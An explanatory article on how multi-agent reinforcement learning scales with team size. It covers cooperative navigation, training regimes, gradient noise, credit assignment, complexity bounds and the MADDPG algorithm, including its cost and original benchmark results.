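# How multi-agent reinforcement learning scales with the number of agents, and why team size and team make-up are hard to change after training

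## What multi-agent reinforcement learning trains, and the three questions about scale

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a kind of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. An agent can be a robot, a traffic signal or a character in a video game. The designers choose a reward, a number that rises when things go well, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agents' behaviour to collect more of it. Researchers have tried MARL on vehicle fleets, traffic lights, warehouses and power networks, where the number of agents matters. A city has hundreds of junctions, and a warehouse with eight robots this year may have twelve next year, two of them a different model.

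In a small, widely used test task, three robots on a flat surface must cover three landmarks without bumping into each other. Nobody tells a robot which landmark to take. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) called the task cooperative navigation in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains reinforcement-learning software, provides the current version, *Simple Spread*. Its team size is a single setting, N, so going from three robots and three landmarks to thirty of each means changing one number, but it is a much bigger change for the learning algorithm.

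### States, actions and rewards

The state is the full description of the world at one moment. In *Simple Spread*, it consists of the position of every robot and landmark and the velocity of every robot. An observation is the part of the state that one agent receives. Each robot receives its own velocity and position (four numbers), the relative position of each landmark (two numbers each), the relative position of each other robot (two each), and a message slot for each other robot (two each, always zero because the robots in this task are silent). That makes 6N numbers for a team of N, or 18 for a team of three and 180 for a team of thirty. The observation leaves out the other robots' velocities, so it is not the full state.

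An action is what an agent does in one time step. Each robot has five actions: stay put, or move left, right, down or up. The joint action is the list of all the agents' actions at that step, so three robots have 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 possible joint actions.

According to the Farama Foundation's source code, the reward in this task has two parts. The team part is the negative sum of each landmark's distance to the nearest robot, so zero is a perfect score. The individual part is −1 for each collision a robot is in. By default, each part has a weight of one half. If the three distances add up to 1.0 while robots A and B are touching, A and B each receive −1.0 for that step and C receives −0.5.

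### Policies, values and critics

A policy, or actor, is the function that turns an agent's observation into an action, and it is now nearly always a neural network. Training looks for policies that collect a lot of reward over a whole episode, which lasts 25 steps in *Simple Spread*. This is difficult because a good move may bring reward only ten steps later.

The Q-function, or action value, accounts for delayed rewards. Q(s, a) is the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and carries on from there. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 (Lowe and colleagues used 0.95). An agent that knew the true Q-function of the best possible behaviour could pick the action with the highest value every time.

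Temporal-difference learning is the usual way to estimate these values. After every step the algorithm compares its old estimate with the reward that arrived plus its estimate for the new situation, and corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the gap. In Q-learning, the best-known version, the rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where s′ is the new situation and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Suppose a robot's estimate for moving left is −10. It moves left, receives −1, and its best estimate from the new position is −7. The new evidence points to −1 + 0.95 × (−7) = −7.65, so the old estimate was too gloomy by 2.35. That gap is the temporal-difference error. With α at 0.1, the estimate moves from −10 to −9.765. Early programs kept such estimates in a table. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and trains it to make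 the squared error small.

Many methods train a separate policy network and use the learned value function, called the critic, only to evaluate it. The update makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic predicted and less likely if it turns out worse. The critic is needed only during training, which becomes important as teams grow.

### Markov games and Dec-POMDPs

Most of the field uses one of two formal models, which differ mainly in how they assign rewards to agents. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state for every state and joint action, and a separate reward function for each agent. Each agent tries to maximise its own discounted total reward. The agents' rewards may agree, conflict or partly agree, so the model also covers opponents. When agents receive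 only observations of the state, as Lowe and colleagues assumed, the model is called a partially observable Markov game.

The Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, is the special case in which the whole team shares one reward. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by sets of agents, states, actions and observations, a transition rule, an observation rule, and a reward R(s, **a**) that depends on the state and the joint action **a**. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own history of observations and actions. Many papers feed the policy only the latest observation. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than ones with a memory, though they do fine in easy cases.

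*Simple Spread* can be a Markov game or a Dec-POMDP, depending on its settings. By default, a collision penalises only the robots involved, so their rewards differ and the task is a Markov game. Setting the weight of the individual part of the reward to zero gives every robot the same reward but removes the collision penalty. If each robot also observes only its nearest few neighbours, the task is clearly a Dec-POMDP. Agents that share a reward can use a single critic, whereas agents with different rewards each need their own.

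### Who receives which information, and when

MARL methods fall into three training regimes, which differ in the information available to the learning algorithm during training and to each agent when it acts.

| Regime | What the learning algorithm uses | What an agent acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised training and execution | One agent's own observations and actions, and the reward | Its own observations |
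| Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) | All agents' observations and actions, sometimes the full state | Its own observations |
| Centralised training and execution | All agents' observations and actions | All agents' observations, through one controller |

In the decentralised regime, each robot learns separately and treats the other two as part of its environment, so any single-agent method can be used. At the other extreme, one controller reads all 54 numbers (18 from each of the three robots) and picks one of the 125 joint actions. This allows the tightest coordination, but the robots need fast and reliable communication for as long as they operate, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of robots. Thirty robots have 5³⁰ joint actions, more than 900 billion billion.

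CTDE falls between the two and is the most common choice. Training usually happens in a simulator, where everything is visible, so the algorithm can use all of it. MADDPG, from Lowe and colleagues, gives each agent a critic that receives every agent's observations and actions. QMIX gives each agent its own Q-function and uses a mixing network to combine their values into one team value. After training, the critics and the mixing network are normally discarded. Each robot keeps only its own policy or Q-function and acts on its own 18 numbers.

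The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the table suggests. Amato says that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and counts as CTDE almost anything that uses extra information or coordination during learning. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly. It separates out methods in which a central controller gathers the experience and then teaches decentralised "students" to imitate it, because that controller still has to handle the full joint action space during training. Papers often classify the Multi-Agent Transformer, a sequence model that picks the agents' actions one after another, as CTDE, although in its standard form it needs every agent's observation while the team is acting.

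### One network for several agents

With parameter sharing, several agents use the same network weights. The three robots run copies of one policy, which is trained on the experience of all three. They can still act differently because each robot feeds the network its own observation.

An agent ID is an extra input, such as the robot's number, that tells a shared network which agent it is acting for. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that one shared policy with agent IDs can represent every agent's best individual policy, but this does not guarantee that training will find such a shared policy.

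Padding fills unused input slots with zeros, so that a network with a fixed input size can take observations of different lengths. *Simple Spread* does this when a user asks for more neighbours than the team contains.

Masking plays the same role for outputs. The shared network produces a value for every action that any agent might have, and each agent ignores the values of actions it cannot take. *Specializing Inter-Agent Communication in Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning using Agent Class Information* (2020) combined padding with masking for a team of several classes and also left the ignored values out of the temporal-difference error. It reported faster training than with a separate network module for each class.

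### Three questions about scale

Scale raises three questions: how many agents a method can train together, whether the team can change size after training, and whether the kinds of agent in it can change too. People tend to treat these as one question, but a method can do very well on one and badly on another.

Training size is the most familiar of the three questions. A MADDPG critic takes in 54 observation values and three actions for three robots, and 5,400 observation values and thirty actions for thirty robots. Much of the work on large teams tries to shrink that input. Mean-field Q-learning, for example, replaces the other agents' actions with their average. Measuring how much more training a larger team needs is hard, because adding agents often changes the task too. *Simple Spread* places its robots at random in a square with sides of length 2, whatever the team size. Each robot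 is a disc of radius 0.15, so thirty of them would cover a little over half of the square, which makes avoiding collisions a different problem.

The scalability experiment in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem. It measures how much interaction with the environment training needs for teams of 2 to 128 agents that must reach targets on a grid. The grid grows with the team, from 14 by 14 cells for four agents to 80 by 80 for 128, so each agent keeps about fifty cells. Every team size has the same budget of roughly two billion transitions, counting each agent's step separately. This amounts to 279,018 batches of episodes for four agents but only 1,526 for 128. Whether a large team needs a lot of interaction to train therefore depends partly on whether one counts agent steps or episodes.

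Changing the team size after training is a separate question, because the robots already have their policies. A policy trained in the three-robot version of *Simple Spread* takes 18 numbers as input, but in a team of thirty it would receive 180, so it could not run. If each robot observes only its two nearest teammates and three nearest landmarks, the observation stays at 18 numbers for any larger team and the old policy will run. Tests would still be needed to show whether it behaves sensibly among thirty robots.

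*Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025) describes such a test, in which policies trained with three agents on a navigation task controlled teams of up to 96, without further training, in a world that grew with the team. Even at the largest size, the success rate was above 90 per cent, with fewer than five collisions per agent. Running trained policies unchanged in a different team is called a zero-shot change. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) distinguishes this from a warm start, a weaker form of reuse in which the old policy is the starting point for more training at the new size. Both save effort, but only a zero-shot change helps when a robot breaks down mid-job.

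Teams also differ in the kinds of agent they contain. Terry and colleagues call a team homogeneous if reordering its members would not change how the game behaves, which requires identical actions, observations and rewards and the same effect on the world. Any other team is heterogeneous. Other researchers also use "heterogeneous" for identical machines that have learned different roles. Suppose someone replaces one of the three robots with a slower model. It still produces 18 numbers and has the same five actions, so the software runs without errors, but the other two robots learned to work with a faster teammate. If the replacement also has a sixth action, such as lifting an arm, the shared network has no output for it. Padding and masking can make room for such an action if the designer knows about it before training, so a method that can train a mixed team may still be unable to add a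 new kind of agent later.

"Scalable" in a paper's title may refer to any of these, or only to speed or memory. In the title of the 96-agent study, it refers to changing the team's size after training; only three agents learned together. The survey *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "scalability" to mean coping with large numbers of agents during learning, including the computing time and memory required. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) instead times the finished system with 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 agents, and finds that running time grows in proportion to their number. Training takes under 27 minutes on an ordinary processor whatever the team size, because the method trains one policy for each type of building and copies it. The team can therefore grow from 7 to 1,000 agents, but the number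 of types stays fixed at two. The method is also meant for problems with separable dynamics, where one agent's actions do not change how another agent's own situation develops, which rules out robots that block each other's way.

According to the same paper, CTDE methods need retraining whenever N changes because the centralised critic takes every agent's states and actions as input. The critic is discarded after training, so this explains why training cannot simply continue at a new team size, but not why the trained robots could not run at one. Three cooperative-navigation robots cannot work as thirty because the policy they keep after training accepts only an 18-number input.

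## Why learning gets harder as agents are added

Training gets harder with team size for four connected reasons. The number of joint actions multiplies, each agent's teammates keep changing as they learn, the teammates' random choices add noise to each agent's learning signal, and a shared reward does not show which agents earned it. Fixing one of these problems often makes another worse.

### The joint action space

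A team of N robots with five actions each has 5ᴺ joint actions, so going from three robots to ten raises the number from 125 to 9,765,625. Listing each robot's actions separately takes 15 entries for three robots and 50 for ten.

The number of combinations is a problem for any algorithm that has to treat them one at a time. A Q-table for the whole team needs an entry for every joint action in every state. The Q-learning rule takes a maximum over the next joint actions, which for ten robots means comparing 9.8 million values at each update. Exploration also takes longer. If ten robots tried a new joint action at every step of 25-step episodes, they would need 390,625 episodes to try each one once, and that would cover only a single situation.

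A neural network can avoid the table by taking the joint action as an input, as the MADDPG critic does, but it still has to produce sensible values for millions of combinations that did not appear in training. This matters most when the algorithm learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. *Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025) explains that such an algorithm drifts towards actions missing from the log, whose values it can only guess, and that the errors compound quickly because the joint action space grows exponentially with the number of agents. The paper adds that earlier methods for this setting had mostly been tested with few agents. Its own tests used up to 50.

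The number of joint actions overstates the difficulty when agents barely affect each other. If three robots with five actions each work in separate rooms, the team's value is the sum of three individual values, and 15 numbers are enough to describe it instead of 125. Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks*, say that the difficulty depends on how many agents there are, how much they rely on each other, how much they must communicate and how diverse they are. This is why some benchmarks with few agents are harder to scale than others with many. Methods for large teams, such as mean-field Q-learning, usually assume some simple structure in how agents affect each other.

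### A moving target

Decentralised training avoids the joint action space, because each robot treats the others as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, says that this is exactly right if the other agents' policies are frozen and wrong if they are learning at the same time. From robot A's point of view, the probability of the next state s′ is an average over what B and C might do:

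P(s′ | s, a_A) = Σ π_B(a_B | s) π_C(a_C | s) P(s′ | s, a_A, a_B, a_C)

where the sum runs over the actions of B and C, and π_B and π_C are their policies. The physics of the task, the last term on the right, never changes. The policies change with every update, so the left side changes as well. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

When robots learn together, each one's estimates can become wrong as its teammates change their behavior. Suppose robot A heads for a landmark, and early in training robot B heads for the same one half of the time. If the penalty for a collision is 0.5, A's expected penalty for the move is 0.25. Later B learns to go elsewhere nine times in ten, and the expected penalty falls to 0.05. A's earlier estimate is now off by 0.2, although A has done nothing differently. B has the same problem with A, and in a team of thirty each robot has 29 teammates changing at once.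 The proofs that Q-learning converges assume that the environment responds to actions with fixed probabilities. Yang and Wang (2020), in *An Overview of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Game Theoretical Perspective*, cite a proof that policy-gradient learning can fail to converge even in simple games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

Non-stationarity also makes stored experience outdated. Deep Q-learning and related algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and draw random batches from it, so they can learn from each step many times. Lowe and colleagues used a buffer of a million steps and updated their networks after every 100 new steps, so a full buffer went back 10,000 updates. With a single learner, old records remain accurate because the result of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it. With several learners, a record of A moving left and bumping into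 B reflects how B behaved up to 10,000 updates ago. If B has since learned to keep clear, A is learning to avoid a collision that would no longer happen.

Geng and colleagues describe two fixes. One gives old records less weight, and the other adds an input to each agent's value function that indicates how old a record is. MADDPG instead stores every agent's action with each step. Given the joint action, the probability of the next state doesn't depend on any agent's policy, so old records stay valid. However, Geng and colleagues note that the critic then has to learn over the joint action space again.

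Single-agent methods do not seem to carry over to teams with identical rewards as easily as Yang and Wang suggest. They treat these teams as an exception in which each agent can safely act for itself. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating such a team as one decision-maker gives the right best value but does not determine which of several equally good joint actions the agents will take. With two robots and two landmarks to cover, "A left, B right" is as good as "A right, B left". The value to A of going left depends on what B currently tends to do, even though both get the same reward.

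### Noise in the learning signal

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy in a direction estimated from sampled play, and the estimate can be poor. Lowe and colleagues illustrate this with N agents who each choose 0 or 1 once, starting with probability one half for each. If the team gets a reward of 1 only when every agent chooses 1, the chance that an estimate from one round of play points in the right direction is 0.5^N, so it halves with each added agent. The proof in their appendix uses this reward. Their proposition as printed instead rewards the team whenever all the agents make the same choice, and the result fails for that version. At the starting point, if one agent becomes more likely to choose 1, "all 1" gains exactly as much probability as "all 0" loses, so the true gradient is zero and there is no right direction.

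Let θᵢ be the probability that agent i chooses 1. The expected reward is the product of all the θs. Its slope with respect to any one of them is the product of the others, which is 0.5ᴺ⁻¹ at the start, or 0.25 for three agents. Every agent should therefore raise its θ. The one-sample estimate multiplies the reward by the slope of the log-probability of the agent's choice, which is +2 for choosing 1 and −2 for choosing 0. If everyone chooses 1, every agent gets +2 and moves the right way. In any other round the reward is zero, the estimate is zero and nobody learns anything. A single sample thus points the right way with probability 0.5ᴺ, which is 1 in 8 for three agents, 1 in 1,024 for ten and less than one in a billion for thirty. The average estimate for three agents is 2 × 1/8 = 0.25, which matches the true slope. (The appendix drops the factor of 2, but this does not affect the probability.)

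Lowe and colleagues offer this as an example of high variance, yet they also note that the variance falls as N grows. It falls from 0.44 for three agents to 0.004 for ten. The useful signal shrinks faster, so its ratio to the standard deviation drops from 0.38 to 0.03. Nearly all samples give a gradient of zero, and none pushes an agent the wrong way. The example is therefore more about rare rewards than high variance. It is closely related to the joint action problem, since the team has to hit one combination out of 2ᴺ by luck. The difficulty is greatest at the start of training. Once each of ten agents chooses 1 with probability 0.9, the team succeeds in 35 per cent of rounds.

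With a small change to the reward, the noise does grow with team size. Suppose the team scores one point for each agent that chooses 1, and the algorithm subtracts the average score, N/2, before each update. The correct signal for every agent is then 1, whatever the team size. But the score also depends on the other agents' choices, so the variance of a one-round estimate is exactly N − 1. In a team of 101, the noise has a standard deviation ten times the signal. Averaging over more rounds reduces the noise, but the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N − 1.

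Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved a general version. They compared the gradient estimate of an agent whose critic receives everyone's actions with that of an agent whose critic receives only its own. The variance of the first exceeds that of the second by at most

(N − 1) (εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where ε is the largest amount by which any one agent's action can beat or fall short of its average alternative, B is the largest slope of the log-probability of an action, and γ is the discount factor. Going from three agents to thirty raises this limit 14.5-fold. It is a ceiling, so the extra noise in a particular task may be much smaller.

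This result seems to conflict with Lowe and colleagues' explanation of MADDPG, that a critic with access to everyone's actions reduces variance, because Kuba and colleagues assume that both critics are exact. An exact individual critic has already averaged over the teammates' actions, while a critic that receives those actions passes their variation on to the policy. In practice, an individual critic has to learn the average from noisy data about changing teammates, which is the problem Lowe and colleagues have in mind. Kuba and colleagues also show that a counterfactual baseline, which compares an agent's action with its own alternatives while holding the teammates' actions fixed, removes the factor N − 1 from the limit. In the points game above, it removes the noise entirely.

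Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the growth. When agents share a reward and learn from the sampled return, they write the variance of one agent's gradient estimate approximately as

σ²_self + (N − 1) σ²_others

where the two terms are the noise from the agent's own exploration and from each teammate's. They checked this in a one-step game in which N agents each assign a unit of demand to one of N resources and all pay a shared cost for congestion. The game is simple enough to compute the true gradient. The variance around it rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. Yang and Liu call the growth almost linear. It is in fact somewhat faster, a 640-fold rise for 300 times as many agents, perhaps because the number of resources grows too.

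### Credit assignment

Noise from teammates would matter less if each agent knew its own contribution, but with a shared reward every agent receives the same number. Suppose robot A moves 0.1 closer to its landmark while B and C each move 0.1 away from theirs. The sum of the distances rises by 0.1, the reward falls, and the update makes all three moves less likely, including A's good one. Working out how much each agent contributed to the shared reward is called the credit assignment problem.

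In the points game, choosing 1 is always the better action. But when an agent in a team of three chooses 1, the team's score is still below average 25 per cent of the time, and the update then discourages the choice. This happens 38 per cent of the time in a team of 11 and 46 per cent in a team of 101, where the direction of a single update to an agent is close to random.

Learning can be hard with only two agents when one depends on the other. Lowe and colleagues tested a task in which a "speaker" knows which of three landmarks is the target but cannot move, and a "listener" can move but does not know the target. If the speaker sends the right message and the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalised for a correct action. They trained the pair with each of five standard single-agent methods. After 25,000 episodes, the listeners reached the target in only 14 to 32 per cent of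 episodes. The typical listener had learned to ignore the messages and go to the middle of the landmarks. Lowe and colleagues suggest that the inconsistent learning signal is a main cause. Some evidence for this is that ordinary policy-gradient methods did learn when the listener only had to reproduce the speaker's information in a single step, or when the starting positions were fixed and evenly spaced.

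A related failure is the "lazy agent", which contributes nothing while its teammates do the work. Under a team reward, it receives the same reward as its teammates, so it has no direct incentive to change. Individual rewards solve this but can change the task. In *Simple Spread*, the individual collision penalty makes it clear which robots are responsible for a collision, but if the penalty is weighted too heavily, a robot may hang back and leave a landmark uncovered.

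Yang and Liu attribute the noise to credit assignment. They argue that the usual remedies, such as counterfactual baselines and QMIX's splitting of the team value, still extract each agent's signal from the shared return, so the noise still grows with N. Kuba and colleagues' theorem on counterfactual baselines seems to contradict this, but it again assumes an exact critic. A real critic has to learn the value of joint actions from the shared return.

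Their own method adds a second signal, taken from an engineering model of the system, that tells each agent whether its action moved the system towards an efficient state. They tested it on a task where agents assign computing jobs to servers, against two standard policy-gradient methods: MAPPO, whose critic uses information from the whole team, and IPPO, where each agent has its own critic. With two agents, all three did about equally well. With ten, the new method scored −9.7, against −29.4 for MAPPO and −28.7 for IPPO (closer to zero is better), even though the two older methods trained for 2.5 times as many episodes. They also used the new method to train 1,500 agents. The results fit the noise explanation, and MAPPO's centralised critic did not help. But the new method also used information about what an efficient system looks like, which the others lacked, so the comparison does not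 show how much of the gap is due to noise alone.

### How hard the problem is in principle

Even without trial-and-error learning, finding the best policies is hard for a planner who knows the rules of the environment exactly. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) studies the problem of deciding whether any set of policies can reach a given total reward in a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps, smaller than the number of states. It proves that for any fixed number of agents, two or more, this problem is NEXP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems whose solutions can take exponential time to write down and check. No algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time. For a single agent, the same problem takes polynomial time if the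 agent observes the full state, and the known exact algorithms take exponential time if it observes only part of it.

A policy with memory assigns an action to every history of observations. With two possible observations and three steps, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 histories, so an agent with five actions has 5¹⁴, or about 6.1 billion, possible policies. Two such agents have about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ possible pairs of policies.

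The proof turns a puzzle known to be hard into a two-agent task. The puzzle is to tile a square floor under rules about which tile types may lie next to each other. In the task, the environment picks two squares at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile type without knowing which square the other was shown. The team loses a point if the two answers break a rule, or if both agents got the same square and gave different answers. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor, and a short description can specify an enormous floor.

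The jump in difficulty in this theorem comes between one agent and two, so it does not show how much harder thirty agents are than three. The theorem also covers only exact solutions in the worst case, and problems with more structure can be easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem drops to NP-complete, a much lower class, when each agent's actions and observations do not influence the others' and the team's observations together reveal the full state. If the team also has a single goal state and every action has the same cost, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

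### Can a learner avoid exponential growth?

Theorists measure how hard learning is by sample complexity, the amount of experience an algorithm needs to guarantee a result close to its target. They use the term "curse of multiagency" for sample complexity that grows exponentially with the number of agents. Whether an algorithm can avoid this growth depends on the target.

Most of this work concerns Markov games in which each agent has its own reward. The classic goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency* (2023) cites a lower bound showing that, in general, this takes a number of samples exponential in the number of agents. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find. In this kind of equilibrium, a shared random draw selects a plan for all the agents, and no agent would gain by deciding before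 the draw to ignore the plan and follow its own policy.

For this easier target, the exponential growth disappears. *V-Learning* (2021) gave the first algorithm to achieve this, with each agent running its own learner. Earlier methods needed experience in proportion to the product of the agents' action counts, which is 9.8 million for ten robots. The experience V-learning needs grows with the largest single action count, which is 5, though it depends more steeply on the length of an episode. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes bounds that grow with the sum of the action counts, which is 50 for the ten robots. These bounds are the best possible when the number of agents is fixed, but whether that also holds for a growing team is an open question.

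However, the agents need a common source of randomness when they act, and the result may not be very good. Teams with a shared reward can avoid the need for common randomness. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists an algorithm that finds a Nash equilibrium with polynomially many samples in Markov potential games, which include shared-reward teams. But the equilibrium can be a bad one. Suppose the agents earn 1 if they all choose action 1, 0.5 if they all choose action 0, and nothing otherwise. Everyone choosing action 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because any agent that switches alone reduces the reward to zero. Guaranteeing the best joint policy can still take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of agents. If only one of the 9.8 million joint actions earns a reward, and there are no clues to which one, any algorithm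 has to try about half of them on average to find it.

These bounds are polynomial in the number of states, but in a robot team the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of robots. Three robots on a grid of 100 cells can be arranged in a million ways, and ten in 10²⁰, if robots may share a cell. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) handles large state spaces without exponential growth, in games where the agents must also cope with uncertainty about the environment. To do so, it assumes that the game has a linear structure and that the learner can query a simulator from any state. A simulator is often available, but few robot tasks are linear in the required sense.

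## Critics that see every agent: MADDPG and its successors

Lowe and colleagues tackled the moving-target problem with MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), a centralised-critic method. Later centralised-critic methods mostly differ from it in how many critics they train and what each critic takes as input and outputs. These choices largely determine how training scales with the number of agents.

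### How MADDPG learns

MADDPG builds on DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions. A DDPG actor is deterministic, so it always produces the same action for the same observation. The action is a list of numbers, such as the push in each direction. The critic estimates the action's value with a neural network, so the algorithm can calculate how a small change in the action would change the estimate. It then adjusts the actor's weights to move the action in the direction that raises the estimate.

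In MADDPG, every agent i has its own actor μᵢ, which receives only the observation oᵢ, and its own critic Qᵢ, which receives everyone's observations and actions. Training repeats five steps:

1. Every agent takes the action aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ), plus some random noise for exploration.
2. The algorithm stores a record with everyone's observations before and after the step, everyone's actions and everyone's rewards.
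3. For each agent, it draws a batch of old records and computes a target from each one: yᵢ = rᵢ + γ Q̄ᵢ(o₁′, …, o_N′, a₁′, …, a_N′). Here o_k′ is agent k's next observation and a_k′ = μ̄_k(o_k′) is its next action. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target steady. The critic's loss is the average of (Qᵢ(o₁, …, o_N, a₁, …, a_N) − yᵢ)².
4. It moves the actor's weights θᵢ along the average of ∇θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) ∇aᵢ Qᵢ(o₁, …, o_N, a₁, …, a_N), with aᵢ set to μᵢ(oᵢ). The second factor is the direction in which the agent's action should change, and the first translates it into changes to the weights.
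5. It moves each slow copy one per cent of the way towards the current network.

In the earlier example, robots A and B collide and receive −1.0 each, while C receives −0.5. If all three slow critics output −8 for the next situation, the targets are −1.0 + 0.95 × (−8) = −8.6 for A and B, and −8.1 for C.

A critic that takes B's and C's actions as inputs does not have to average over what B and C might do. Whatever the policies π are,

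P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N, π₁, …, π_N) = P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N)

so the environment is stationary from the critic's point of view. This covers only the transitions. The value that a critic has to learn also depends on what the teammates will do later, and their policies keep changing. That is why step 3 recomputes the next actions with up-to-date policies instead of reading them from the record.

Step 4 has no such correction. Iqbal and Sha's *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that MADDPG takes the teammates' actions from the stored records when it updates an actor, which can leave agents uncoordinated. If B used to head for the left landmark and now heads for the right one, A's actor may still be learning to avoid the left one.

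Step 3 also needs access to the other agents' policies. Lowe and colleagues tried having each agent learn approximate copies of those policies from recorded actions instead. On their speaker-and-listener task, this reached the same success rate as using the true policies, even though the speaker's copy of the listener's policy was fairly inaccurate. In a team of thirty, each agent would need 29 copies, or 870 across the team.

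### Different rewards and different actions

Each critic learns from its own agent's reward, so agents can have conflicting rewards. In Lowe and colleagues' covert communication task, Alice sends Bob a message that Eve tries to read, and Alice and Bob lose reward when Eve succeeds, so one critic trained on a single team reward could not represent both sides.

Each agent has its own actor, so agents can have different observations and actions. The speaker observes only the colour of the target and outputs a message, while the listener observes the landmarks and outputs a movement. Their networks can have different shapes because neither uses the other's weights. The critics' input list gets longer or shorter depending on the size of the observations and actions. Step 4 needs a slope, so for discrete messages Lowe and colleagues used the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which approximates a choice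 among options with numbers that vary smoothly.

Deep Q-learning cannot easily use extra information only during training. It picks actions with its Q-function, so that function generally cannot take inputs that will be missing when the agent acts. In an actor-critic method, only the critic needs the extra information.

### What the critics cost

Each robot in cooperative navigation observes 6N numbers and has five actions, so one critic takes in N(6N + 5) numbers. That is 69 for three robots and 5,550 for thirty. If the critic's first layer has 64 units, Lowe and colleagues' default, that layer has 69 × 64 = 4,416 weights, and the three critics together have about 13,000. Thirty critics with 355,200 weights each have about 10.7 million. Ten times as many robots need 800 times as many weights, because the total grows roughly with N³. (For this task Lowe and colleagues used 128 units, which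 doubles both totals.)

Lowe and colleagues say that the input to MADDPG's critic grows linearly with the number of agents, N, depending on what the input contains. The growth is linear if each agent's observation has a fixed length. In cooperative navigation, each added agent brings its own observation and lengthens every other agent's, so the input grows with N².

Either of two changes makes each critic's input grow linearly with the number of robots, N. If each robot observes only its nearest neighbours, as in the 18-number version described earlier, a critic for thirty robots takes in 30 × 23 = 690 numbers. Each critic could instead receive the state once, as 6N numbers for positions and velocities, plus 5N for the actions, which makes 330 in total. The 5,400 observation numbers in the original input mostly repeat the same positions thirty times, and 1,740 of them are message slots that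 always hold zero. With either change, the total number of weights across all critics still grows with N², because the number of critics grows too.

Published descriptions of how MADDPG scales disagree partly because they count different things. Iqbal and Sha say that its input grows quadratically with the number of agents, N. Jensen and Goppelsroeder (2026), in *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic*, describe linear growth for one critic and quadratic growth for all of them together. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward* (2020) also gives a quadratic count for the parameters of all the critics. These last two counts assume that observations have a fixed length, so they miss a third factor of N in tasks like cooperative navigation, where observations get longer as agents are added.

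In addition to the networks' computation, fetching old records from memory can take up much of the training time. In *Scalability Bottlenecks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Gogineni, Wei and colleagues (2023) timed MADDPG and two close relatives on a predator-prey task with 3 to 48 agents. Updating the networks took about 35 per cent of training time with three agents and about 90 per cent with 48. On average, 61 per cent of that update time went on fetching records. Each agent draws its own batch and reads every agent's part of it, so the number of reads grows with the square of the number of agents. Faster memory handling or parallel sampling would shorten the fetching without changing what the agents learn.

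### The original experiments

Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with independent DDPG agents. They trained the agents until the results settled, then measured behaviour over 1,000 further episodes. The table gives some of their results. In tasks with an opponent, the opponent trained with DDPG in both columns.

| Task | Learning agents | Measure | MADDPG | Independent DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
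| Cooperative communication (speaker and listener) | 2 | Target reached | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Cooperative navigation | 3 | Collisions per episode | 0.209 | 0.375 |
| Cooperative navigation | 6 | Collisions per episode | 1.366 | 1.585 |
| Physical deception (hide the target from an adversary) | 2 and an adversary | Team reaches target | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Physical deception | 4 and an adversary | Team reaches target | 69.6% | 18.4% |
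| Predator-prey, prey 30% faster | 3 predators and a prey | Catches per episode | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| Covert communication | Alice, Bob and Eve | Bob's success minus Eve's | 52.4 points | 25.1 points |

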